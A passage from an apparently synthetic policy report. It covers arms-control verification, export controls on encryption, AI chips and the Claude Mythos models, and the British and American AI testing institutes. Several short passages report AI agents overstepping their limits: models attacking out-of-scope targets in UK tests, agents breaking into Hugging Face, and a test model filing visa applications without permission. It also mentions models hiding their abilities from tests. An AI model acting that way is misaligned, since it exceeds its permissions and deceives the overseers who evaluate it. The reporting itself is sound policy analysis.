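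Chemical and biological weapons also differ greatly in the quantities needed. Tucker notes that an army needs tonnes of mustard gas or sarin, but only a few kilograms of dried anthrax, which a 50-litre fermenter could produce within weeks. Counting stocks, as nuclear inspectors do, achieves little when the stock can multiply. A single *E. coli* bacterium weighs about a trillionth of a gram. According to Brown, it can divide every 15 minutes, so with enough food it could become a gram of bacteria in about ten hours.

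Commercial secrecy was another objection. Three American trade associations for the drug, biotechnology and animal-health industries wrote that the proposed visits would endanger companies' research. Drug companies had more to fear from visitors than most chemical companies did, because a production line's layout or a strain of microbe could be a trade secret. They had also had a bad experience in 1994, when Russian officials toured a Pfizer plant in Indiana under a separate arrangement that the State Department handled poorly. According to Tucker, the main drug-industry association wanted challenge inspections to go ahead only if three quarters of the new organisation's council voted for them. Under the chemical treaty, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council vote to stop it.

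The United States also had secrets to protect. Mahley said that it had the largest biodefence programme of any country in the talks and therefore the most to lose. Six weeks later, American journalists revealed that the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb, and that the Pentagon had assembled a small germ factory from commercially available parts. Officials described both projects as defensive, but inspectors would have struggled to confirm that. The Pentagon project also showed that a violator would need to buy little.

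Brown describes an American trial visit that ran into the same problem. The visitors learned a limited amount of confidential information, yet found it "almost impossible" to establish that the site was innocent. When the hosts closed an area to protect secrets, the visitors grew more suspicious, even though the hosts offered other evidence. The site belonged to the government, so the trial is weaker evidence of how a visit to a drug company would have gone.

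Mahley judged the protocol by whether it would produce complete and accurate information, but its supporters had claimed only that it would make cheating riskier. He was right that nobody could have kept a complete inventory, but negotiators had also discussed investigating suspicious outbreaks, which doesn't require one. Such an investigation might have exposed the Sverdlovsk release within months.

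The biological treaty still has no inspectors, and the American rejection of the protocol may not be the only reason. Russia opposed investigating outbreaks, and at least one delegation wanted countries to give up their export controls in return for the protocol. In 2010 Mahley called the chemical treaty an "albatross" around the neck of the biological talks (Dando and Whitby, 2025).

### Why proof of compliance can be dangerous

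In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that failures of this kind generally occur because inspectors who see enough to prove compliance may also learn how to attack the country. Fear of cheating cannot be the whole reason, they argue, because a country could always let inspectors look everywhere.

A small example with invented numbers illustrates their model. Suppose a country that has promised not to arm could start a secret weapons programme that costs 1 a year, has a 20 per cent chance of success each year, and would bring a gain of 30. A year of cheating would gain the country 0.2 × 30 − 1 = 5 on average, before any loss of concessions. Its rival offers concessions worth 10 in return for compliance, and withdraws them if the programme succeeds or is discovered. If inspectors have a probability *p* of detecting a programme that has not yet succeeded, the country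 can expect to lose concessions worth 10 × (0.2 + 0.8*p*). It will keep its promise if this loss is at least 5, which requires *p* to be at least 37.5 per cent.

Suppose inspections thorough enough to detect more than 60 per cent of cheating would also reveal so much about the inspected country's defences that its rival would rather attack than keep the deal. Any detection rate between 37.5 and 60 per cent is acceptable to both sides. But if the secret programme has a 30 per cent chance of success each year, the necessary detection rate rises to about 71 per cent, and no level of inspection is acceptable to both. A technology that lets a cheat succeed quickly therefore needs more intrusive inspections, which the inspected country has more reason to refuse.

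Iraq is their clearest case. It had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office that had hidden the weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. American officials took his obstruction as evidence that Iraq still had weapons. Coe and Vaynman conclude that the 2003 war would not have happened without this trade-off. The evidence cannot establish that, though Saddam's fear of the inspectors is well documented.

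Negotiators can ease the same trade-off by changing the method of inspection. In the early 1980s the United States proposed letting American and Soviet inspectors visit any missile site at any time, then realised that it could not accept this itself. The 1987 treaty instead allowed continuous monitoring at one plant, with a sensor that could detect whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of other missiles.

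Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be safer at civilian sites that hold few other secrets, though they did not study the two weapons conventions. Most chemical plants fit that description, but biodefence laboratories do not, and inspecting a drug company could expose its trade secrets.

### Which industry frontier AI resembles

Vaynman and Volpe compare 24 weapons technologies by how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use, and by how widely armies and the economy use them. Five, including cyber weapons, drones and modern biotechnology, are widely used and have military uses that are hard to tell from civilian ones. Vaynman and Volpe call this group a "dead zone" for arms control. The biological treaty is the only agreement they found there, and they consider it badly flawed because members cannot verify compliance. They expect AI to fall into the dead zone too, since inspectors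 would need access to the inner workings of systems that also run in many other military and commercial products.

Their categories explain the difference between chemistry and biology less well, since by their own account armies confine both kinds of weapon to specialised units and civilian versions of both technologies are widespread. The number of sites and the quantities involved seem to explain more. On those points, AI resembles the chemical industry at one stage and the biological industry at another.

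Training a frontier model is more like making chemicals in bulk. It happens at a few large, expensive sites, and a regulator can set a threshold in units of computation, as the chemical treaty sets one in tonnes. But AI has no equivalent of that treaty's inspectors. Ansari finds that the European Union's rules, an American order that the government has since revoked and Britain's voluntary system all relied on companies' own figures for computation, with no independent technical means of checking them.

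A finished model is more like a microbe, because anyone with one copy can make more. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) point out that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that experts on both sides can check, such as the neutrons a warhead gives off. No comparable measurement can yet show that an AI system will not do something harmful.

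Frontier companies also have the drug industry's reasons to fear inspection. Their weights and training methods are among their most valuable secrets, and a thorough inspection might have to examine both. Because these companies supply the American military, a foreign inspector could also learn about weapons. An inspector from the company's own government would pose much less military risk, so the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe is a stronger objection to international inspection than to domestic audits.

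Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments might do better to restrict how states use AI rather than which systems they possess, because the effects of an attack are easier to observe. They acknowledge that other states could then respond only after the damage was done. Responding afterward may be tolerable for a limited cyberattack, but it would be little use against an irreversible loss of control over AI.

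The chemical industry's experience also suggests that companies will accept inspectors more readily if refusing them costs sales. AI companies face no equivalent of the chemical weapons treaty's trade restrictions, but governments could create one by buying only from companies that admit inspectors, or by making inspection a condition of access to advanced chips.

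## Export controls on encryption, AI chips and Claude Mythos

A government can attach conditions to advanced chips through export licences. Licensing works best when officials can define the item, the seller knows who will receive it, and the buyer can't get it elsewhere. The United States has tried licensing for encryption software, AI chips and, for 18 days in June 2026, the use of Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

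### Encryption in the 1990s

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Armies and diplomats had long been its main users, and in the early 1990s the State Department still listed it as a munition, along with tanks and missiles. By then banks, software companies and their customers wanted it too, for email and online payments.

The department readily licensed mass-market software only if its keys were short. The usual limit was 40 bits, which allows about 1.1 trillion possible keys, while Americans could buy software with 128-bit keys. In 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, broke the 40-bit encryption in Netscape's browser in eight days on borrowed computers. In 1997 Ian Goldberg, a student at Berkeley, linked 250 machines and broke a 40-bit key in three and a half hours. A 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many possible values, so Goldberg's machines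 would have needed about 26 years to break one at the same rate. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a campaign group, broke a 56-bit key in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000.

In April 1993 the Clinton administration offered a compromise, the Clipper chip. The NSA had designed the chip to give telephone calls fairly strong encryption, but with a built-in key that the government could reconstruct. Two agencies would each hold half of the key, and police with legal authority could ask for both halves. Use of the chip was voluntary, and officials hoped government purchases would make it the standard. Foreign customers had little reason to buy a telephone that the US government could tap. In 1994 Matt Blaze of AT&T Bell Laboratories showed that users could defeat the police-access feature and keep the encryption, which removed much of the government's reason for promoting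 the chip.

The rules were also hard to apply to software. The State Department let an engineer, Philip Karn, export a book that contained printed encryption code, but not a disk containing the same code. Supporters of PGP, a free encryption program, later printed its code as books, shipped them to Europe and scanned the pages.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student who wanted to publish an encryption program, sued the government in 1995. A federal judge held that source code was speech and that the licensing scheme unlawfully restrained it. Two of three appeal judges agreed in May 1999, but their court withdrew the ruling that autumn so that a larger panel could rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing. Hoefer (2026) writes in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that the debates after these suits settled that governments can control intangible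 code. That is true in practice, since some licensing survived, but Bernstein's case never produced a final ruling on how far free speech limits such controls.

Commercial pressure probably did more than the courts to loosen export controls on encryption. In 1996 President Clinton moved most encryption to the Commerce Department's list of dual-use goods, and companies could temporarily export 56-bit products if they promised to add a way for the authorities to recover keys. Few customers wanted that feature. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States. That same year, more than half of the House of Representatives sponsored a bill to lift most controls. In January 2000 the administration allowed companies to export retail encryption of any strength to most of the world after a single technical review.

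Export controls on encryption failed mainly because the method was public and free to copy. The rules bound American sellers but not their foreign competitors, and neither buyers nor sellers had any reason to report violations. The rules did delay the spread of strong encryption, because many companies disliked maintaining two versions and sold the weak one everywhere. That helped American intelligence agencies for some years but left everyone who relied on the weak products less secure. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the old export-strength keys, and that attackers could trick browsers into using them.

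### Chips that Washington approved and Beijing blocked

AI chips suit export controls much better. Nobody can copy one over the internet, and only a few companies can make the most advanced types.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. BIS said it aimed to limit China's ability to buy advanced chips and to make chips "critical for military advantage". The rules covered chips that reached thresholds for both computing power and the speed of data exchange with other chips. Nvidia, the leading American designer, responded with the A800, a chip for China that reached the computing threshold but exchanged data slowly enough to be exempt. After BIS tightened the rules in 2023 to cover the A800, Nvidia designed another chip for China, the H20.

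The Trump administration stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025, then reversed itself that summer and asked for 15 per cent of the revenue. Some former officials objected that the government was trading national-security decisions for money or trade concessions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*. In December 2025 the president also allowed sales of the more powerful H200, for 25 per cent of the revenue.

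Under a rule issued in January 2026, Chinese buyers had to screen their own customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026). China could receive no more than half as many chips as American customers bought, according to the Washington Examiner's *White House approves Nvidia chip sales to China despite bipartisan concerns*. The government's share of revenue creates a conflict of interest like the one at the early Atomic Energy Commission, because the Treasury now loses money each time BIS refuses a licence.

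Outsiders learned how many licences BIS had granted only on November 19, 2026, when Brian Mast, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a legal power to publish the records. The table adds deliveries that the Financial Times reported in August:

| Stage | Number of chips |
|---|---|
| Sales to China requested, December 2025 to May 2026 | 3.4 million |
| Approved by May 11 | 879,868 |
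| Shipped by May | None |
| H200s delivered to ByteDance and Tencent by August | About 20,000 |

The approvals covered both Nvidia and AMD. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that they included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon now lists as Chinese military companies. *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (Mathur, 2026) notes that approval doesn't guarantee delivery. In July the BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived, according to *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026). The August deliveries were about 2 per cent of the chips BIS had approved. Nvidia has since stopped shipping H200s to China.

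The Chinese government did most of the blocking. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told senators that Beijing was holding back purchases to keep investment "focused on their own domestic industry" (quoted in Business Standard's *US clears Nvidia H200 chip sales to Chinese firms*). China's planning agency had to approve each order separately. Even when Beijing relented, it wanted most of the chips to stay in Hong Kong, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*. An allowance of 100,000 chips for one company would need about 125 megawatts of power, and Hong Kong's data centres together have about 581 megawatts.

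Supporters of chip sales argue that China will build its own industry faster if it cannot buy American products. Beijing seems to agree, since it has turned away chips that Chinese companies wanted. But its refusal weakens the case for selling, because Washington cannot keep China dependent on chips that Beijing won't let in. The Congressional Research Service adds that Chinese policy already aimed at self-reliance. The restrictions still appear to slow Chinese AI companies. Tom's Hardware reports that these companies are thought to train their best models on Nvidia hardware, and that DeepSeek failed when it tried to train one on Huawei's chips.

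### Megaspeed and rented computing

A Chinese company that cannot buy a chip can try to have it smuggled, or rent time on it in another country. American investigators suspect that Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that began as an offshoot of a Chinese games business, smuggled chips. Megaspeed denies any wrongdoing. The Justice Department is running a criminal investigation but had not charged the company by late November. NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal* reports, citing Bloomberg's review of trade records, that Megaspeed bought about $4.6 billion of Nvidia equipment and rented much of it to Alibaba.

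The case moved slowly. Investigators opened it in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). The New York Times found that Commerce agents had worked on the case for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and that the case then went to the Justice Department. Commerce said it had followed proper procedure. It did not put Megaspeed and six other companies on its Entity List until November 23, 2026. Suppliers need a licence to sell to companies on the list and should expect a refusal.

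Nvidia had therefore cut off its customer 17 months before the government did. This is weak evidence for self-regulation, because Nvidia acted only after investigators had asked for its records, and by then it had sold Megaspeed billions of dollars' worth of equipment. Although the seller is best placed to know where its chips go, it also has the strongest financial reason not to ask.

Commentators disagree about how much the listing adds. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, said the listing lacked a designation that would extend it to chips made abroad with American technology, which include most of Nvidia's. According to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*, a separate worldwide rule already covers the most advanced chips. If so, the gap matters mainly for weaker ones.

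It had been unclear whether renting chips to a Chinese company was illegal. The October 2023 rules barred exports to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" with its headquarters in China, but did not say whether this covered chips for a data centre that rented computing power to such an entity. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how data centres grew rapidly in Malaysia and its neighbours to meet demand for these rentals.

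A new rule, in force since November 19, 2026, addresses these rentals. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written it, an unusual statement that suggests Commerce had been reluctant. A supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides a large amount of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it works with. That equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to TechCrunch's calculation in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Such a cluster would draw about one megawatt, while the largest AI data centres draw hundreds.

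The rule also covers chips already installed. Before a Malaysian data centre starts renting more than the threshold to a Chinese customer, it must get American permission. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), suppliers must keep records of how the data centre checks who owns its customers, and a refusal to answer counts as a warning sign. Data centres that already had large Chinese customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. Most buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence for advanced chips too, though American-owned companies can report instead.

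Operators can avoid the threshold by splitting work among separate sites. BIS adds up the computing power of "linked" data centres, which share work as a single system, but not of separate ones. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) advises operators to consider whether to separate the computing that serves Chinese customers. Separate clusters are much less useful for training a large model, which needs many chips in constant communication, but they can still serve a finished model to users. The rule will therefore probably restrict training more than use.

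BIS's claim that the 2023 rule always prohibited these rentals is open to legal challenge. BIS used to advise that providing computing power was a service, not an export, because the customer received no goods, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) also notes that BIS's earlier support for a bill giving it power over remote access implies that it thought it lacked that power. Companies that relied on the earlier advice have good grounds to object.

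Congress may settle part of the argument. In January the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42–2 for tighter controls on chip sales despite White House opposition, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). By early December congressional leaders had agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill, according to unnamed people quoted by Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*:

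- The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months, and restrict remote access to advanced chips.
- The Chip Security Act would require exported chips to have a way of tracking their location or keeping an inventory of them.
- The Match Act would restrict sales of the machines that make chips, including those of the Dutch company ASML.

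None of these measures had become law by December 4. Their chances were good, because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, but companies can still get a measure removed late in the process. In 2025 Nvidia and the White House got the Gain AI Act removed, which would have given American customers first claim on scarce chips.

Nvidia's industry group had called location tracking for chips untested and possibly infeasible. But in the week that senators questioned Nvidia's chief executive, the company announced that it would require some overseas cloud providers to use its tracking software. The objection was evidently weaker than the industry had claimed. Reliable tracking would help enforce export licences, and inspectors could also use it to count chips under a treaty.

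### The order that switched off Claude Mythos

Chip export licences control the movement of physical goods. On June 12, 2026, Lutnick applied the same kind of control to the use of two AI models that stayed on servers. According to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, Anthropic needed a licence before giving any "foreign person" anywhere access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5, and faced civil and criminal penalties if it did not comply. The government had introduced a voluntary scheme for working with AI companies only ten days earlier.

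The letter relied on two legal grounds, which lawyers at Mayer Brown set out on Mondaq (2026). One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation that lets BIS tell a company it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that its product will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown considers the risk plausible, given the models' reported ability to find and exploit software flaws. But that regulation concerns particular countries, and the letter required a licence for foreigners of any nationality, whether or not they had links to military intelligence.

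Anthropic had to switch the models off for everyone because it didn't know which users were foreign. An email address and a credit card do not establish citizenship, and a business customer may have employees of many nationalities. Users' locations would not have settled the question either, since the order covered foreigners in the United States. A passport check would have wrongly excluded permanent residents, whom export law does not count as foreign persons. Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and had no system for checking users' citizenship or residency status. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, suggests that a complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose. Perhaps it did, but Anthropic faced criminal penalties and had few safer options.

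Two weeks later, on June 26, Lutnick exempted a list of trusted organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff. The exemption applied to Mythos 5 but not to Fable 5, and restored access for American organisations that operate or protect critical infrastructure. He withdrew all the controls on June 30. In return, Anthropic had agreed to actively look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for releasing future models, and report malicious activity, according to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*.

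The directive thus worked better as a bargaining tool than as an export control. OpenAI also limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the government's request, although it had received no such order. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted extensive safety testing but said he did not like "the idea of the government picking the customers". His concern is reasonable. Officials who can choose a company's customers can also favour its competitors, and in June no published standard limited that choice.

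### Why access is an awkward kind of export

American law already treats some sharing of knowledge within the country as an export. If an engineer in Texas shows controlled technical drawings to a Chinese colleague in the same office, the law calls this a "deemed export" to China, because the colleague can take the knowledge home.

People who use Mythos over the internet receive its answers but not its weights, which stay on Anthropic's servers, and Anthropic can later close their accounts. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that remote use of software was not an export if the user received no underlying technology or code. Export law also defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item. Mayer Brown notes that the June letter did not identify such an item for Anthropic's models.

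The strongest reason to treat access as an export is that a model's answers can transfer ability. A rival can train its own model on enough of them, a process called distillation, and a spy needs only one working attack on a power grid. Hoefer mentions a report, based on a single source, that officials feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos and might copy it through distillation. Anthropic says the government never raised this concern. Even if the report was true, limits on suspicious accounts or dangerous answers would have addressed the problem more precisely than a rule about nationality.

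The November chip rule removed the only specific entry for AI model weights on the export control list, which the Biden administration had added in January 2025 and BIS had never enforced. This made the legal position even stranger, because the government had treated temporary access as an export in June, and a foreign company that obtains the weights can run the model indefinitely and remove its safeguards. The government could still restrict weights through individual letters, but companies would have no published rule to consult beforehand.

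Hoefer describes two ways to decide when a model needs controls. Officials can ask whether the model adds to what an adversary could already do with other tools, or they can restrict any model with a dangerous ability, however common that ability is. The first approach avoids pointless restrictions but requires officials to know what every competing model can do. The second is easier to administer but could eventually cover nearly every frontier model. Anthropic objected in June that public models could already do the same things, an objection that holds only under the first approach.

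### Resilience instead of non-proliferation

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University object to this whole approach in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread gradually because organisations adopt new tools slowly even when inventors move fast. They class export controls on chips and models as non-proliferation, which tries to limit who has a powerful technology. They put licensing and bans on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, in the same category.

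They argue first that non-proliferation cannot last. Many people know how to build capable models, and the cost of reaching a given level of ability keeps falling. A limit that stops a small state this year might have to stop a small company a few years later. Governments would need to watch ever more people and coordinate with more countries, and a single leak could undo the effort.

Second, they argue that trying to keep AI scarce makes society more fragile. If a few companies provide all the AI, thousands of products depend on the same models and share their flaws. A society that relies on keeping dangerous models away from attackers also has less reason to prepare for attackers getting them, and when control fails, it fails all at once.

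Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that the model is the right place to stop misuse. A model that helps write a persuasive email often lacks the information to distinguish marketing from fraud, whereas the recipient's mail system can check the sender, the links and thousands of similar messages. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore put most of the effort into resilience, such as better email filters, faster software repair and screening of orders for synthetic DNA. These defences also work against human attackers and models that nobody has thought to restrict. Open models can also help defenders, as Hugging Face found when it investigated the July breach.

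The effectiveness of an export control on a frontier model depends on how soon an open-weight model can do the same things. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models had trailed the best models by about three months on average. In September 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 on an index that the company Artificial Analysis compiles from several tests. SiliconANGLE reported that Xiaomi put its new open-weight model, MiMo-V2.6-Pro, at 46.3 on the same index, ahead of two other Chinese models at 45 and 44.

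That gap of almost 12 points is substantial, but nobody can reliably convert it into months. The seven-month gap between American and Chinese models that Finke uses is a reasonable rough guide, since the leading open-weight models are Chinese. Officials were worried about Mythos's ability to attack computers, and the lag in that ability may be longer or shorter than the lag on a general index.

Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right that controls on models cannot keep an ability scarce for long. The best reply is that even a few months' delay could make a large difference if defenders used it well. Each software flaw they found with Mythos and repaired before attackers had a comparable model was one fewer to exploit.

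Suppose that defenders repair flaws at a steady rate, so that half of those remaining disappear in each fixed period. The table shows how many would still be open when an equally capable open-weight model arrived. The repair speeds are invented:

| Time to repair half of the flaws | Still open after 3 months | Still open after 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 13% | 1% |
| 12 months | 84% | 67% |

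The first row might describe a browser, which updates itself on most computers within days of a repair. The second is closer to hospital equipment or power station control systems, which their owners may be unable to switch off for an update. After a serious flaw appeared in the widely used software Log4j, an American government review board warned in 2022 that vulnerable copies could remain in use for a decade or longer. A seven-month delay would do little to protect systems like these unless somebody also paid to replace or isolate them.

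The delay is therefore useful only if it is combined with the resilience that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend and if defenders have access to the restricted model in the meantime. The June 12 letter cut off everyone, including defenders, and for two weeks it stopped the repair work that could have justified a restriction. The June 26 exemption was better designed because it gave defenders access before the public. Officials could have prepared the list of exempt defenders in advance.

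Controls on chips can gain more time, because a chip factory can't be copied as easily as software. They can slow the development of the next model, whereas controls on a finished model only delay others in catching up. Narayanan and Kapoor's point about falling costs still applies, because a fixed number of chips can train a more capable model each year as methods improve.

Delay has less value against a model that could help design a disease. Scientists produced the first authorised Covid-19 vaccines in about 11 months, with exceptional funding and years of earlier research, and most of the world waited longer for doses. A seven-month lead would end before a vaccine was ready. But companies that make synthetic DNA can screen their orders now, without knowing which model a future customer might use.

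## What the British and American testing institutes can find out

A government that restricts a model to give defenders a head start must first know what the model can do, preferably before anyone outside the company uses it. Britain and the United States each have a public body that tests frontier models. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is part of the British science ministry. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), within the US Commerce Department. Neither can block a release or compel a company to hand over a model.

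### Similar origins and very different budgets

Britain and the United States each announced an "AI Safety Institute" in November 2023, around the time of an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Britain replaced "Safety" with "Security" in February 2025 to stress crime and national security over subjects such as bias. The Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. The American institute took its present name in autumn 2026, after the president adopted "super intelligence" as the official term for AI.

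Published figures for the American budget differ mainly because of a loan. Congress gave CAISI $10 million in fiscal 2026, as it had in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* adds half of a two-year, $10 million federal technology loan, for a total of about $15 million. Lizzi Lee and Simon Hedlin, writing in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, compare that total with nearly $90 million for UK AISI, which is consistent with the institute's own figure of £66 million a year.

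| | UK AISI | CAISSI |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | £66 million (nearly $90 million) | $10 million, or $15 million with the loan |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | Less than a third of UK AISI's total |
| Compute | Priority use of national research computers | No public figure |
| Access to models | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements |
| Reports on models | Still publishing | Stopped publishing in June 2026 |

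Lee and Hedlin also cite a Stanford University count in which American developers released 59 notable models in 2025 and British developers released one. The products Britain tests are therefore mostly American, although it spends several times as much on testing as the United States does.

The American center still gets considerable access. When CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with weakened safeguards or none, so testers could measure a model's full abilities. The new agreements also allowed testing in classified facilities. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed earlier ones.

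CAISI's difficulties have more to do with its standing in Washington. In April the White House removed its new director, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. His successor resigned within months, and the head of NIST has filled in since, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Transformer reports that the center had apparently tested Anthropic's model days before the June export-control directive, yet had little influence on the decision. It also notes that the safety documents for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI but none by the American center. This may mean the American center contributed less, though companies choose what goes into those documents.

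### What the British tests have found

UK AISI's best-known test is a simulated attack on a company's network. An AI agent has to complete 32 linked steps that would take a human expert roughly two working days. The institute described the test in *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026) and added Claude Mythos Preview, an early version of Mythos, in April. The allowance in the table is the amount of text a model may read and write during one attempt, measured in tokens (words or parts of words).

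| Model | Allowance per attempt | Average steps completed | Completed all 32 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10 million tokens | 1.7 | Never |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 million tokens | 9.8 | Never |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million tokens | 16 | Never |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100 million tokens | 22 | 3 of 10 attempts |

GPT-5.5 soon finished the attack in 2 of 10 attempts, and a later version of Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to rank these models, because a model that succeeds 3 times out of 10 could have a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. But the progress since 2024 is much too large to be due to chance.

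The simulated network had no staff defending it, and the agents faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The results are therefore good evidence about poorly defended networks but weaker evidence about a large bank's network. The two rows for Opus 4.6 also show how easily a tester can underestimate a model. It got over 50% further with ten times the allowance, so an institute that could afford only short tests would have reported a smaller danger.

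The institute has since tested whether agents attack targets outside their assignment. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, a report by The Next Web in September 2026, describes runs with a pre-release version of OpenAI's Astra. In 29.2 per cent of them, the model completed an attack on such targets through software they relied on. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the Hugging Face breach, did so in 6.3 per cent.

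The British test took place entirely in a simulation, and OpenAI had switched off the filters that block dangerous cyber requests, so the figures don't predict how often the public version would misbehave. But OpenAI had also turned off safeguards for its own tests in July, when its agents broke into Hugging Face. Companies normally run models without filters internally, and the British result is a direct warning about that practice.

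### The American arrangement since June 2026

Executive Order 14409, issued on June 2, 2026, gave most of the responsibility for judging frontier models to the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. NIST is one of several bodies they consult. Once the NSA's director has classed a model as a "covered frontier model", its developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and may work with officials to choose those partners.

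Because the scheme counts only cyber abilities, it would not cover a model that was poor at hacking but very good at designing pathogens. The 30 days are also tied to a planned release, so they might never have begun for the research model that led the attack on Hugging Face.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that developers can decline to take part and that 30 days may be too short to find the risks. The order provided no funding. It told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse to coordinate finding and fixing software flaws, but the department had not specifically asked Congress to fund one for 2027.

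The administration finished the voluntary framework in August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, but the official who confirmed this gave no details. Some secrecy is reasonable because a developer that knew the test questions could train a model to pass or to hide what it can do. But that doesn't justify concealing who takes part, how long the tests last or what happens after a bad result.

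### The Super Intelligence Force

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the Super Intelligence Force that President Trump created in October. His vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the group adopted its charter on October 15 and asked the president's science advisers for a report on three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and control of models. The group did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting.

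The Force's most useful project may be a system for companies to give early warning of breaches, hacks and ways around safeguards. Michael is in charge of building it. The Force calls reporting a national-security duty, but UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* notes that the Force has not specified how it would check compliance or what the penalty would be. The charter reportedly leaves open whether the law should require such reports (Hindustan Times, *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*).

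In the first case it handled, a test model at Anthropic had submitted 19 applications for American visas through a public government website in August, and another in May. The State Department processed none of them and found no damage to its systems. A reporting system ought to collect minor incidents like this, because an agent that fills in official forms without permission may do something worse on another website.

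Kupor has said officials will not "sit around and wait for the companies to tell us they've done their work". MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reports that he favours having outside auditors report to company boards and letting the government verify compliance. By early December the companies had promised the White House they would hire these auditors by the end of the year. The board committees required by the September accord were to meet by January 31, 2027, according to *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci* (iDNES.cz, 2026).

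Most of the officials who can check an auditor's work are at CAISSI, whose place in this arrangement is unsettled. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the center's senior officials would move there and answer to the president's science and cyber advisers. In November the Associated Press found that CAISSI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics it quoted fear that political staff could soften or suppress findings, while others expect the center, which was easy to ignore where it was, to gain influence and perhaps money. Both could happen.

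### China's division of the work

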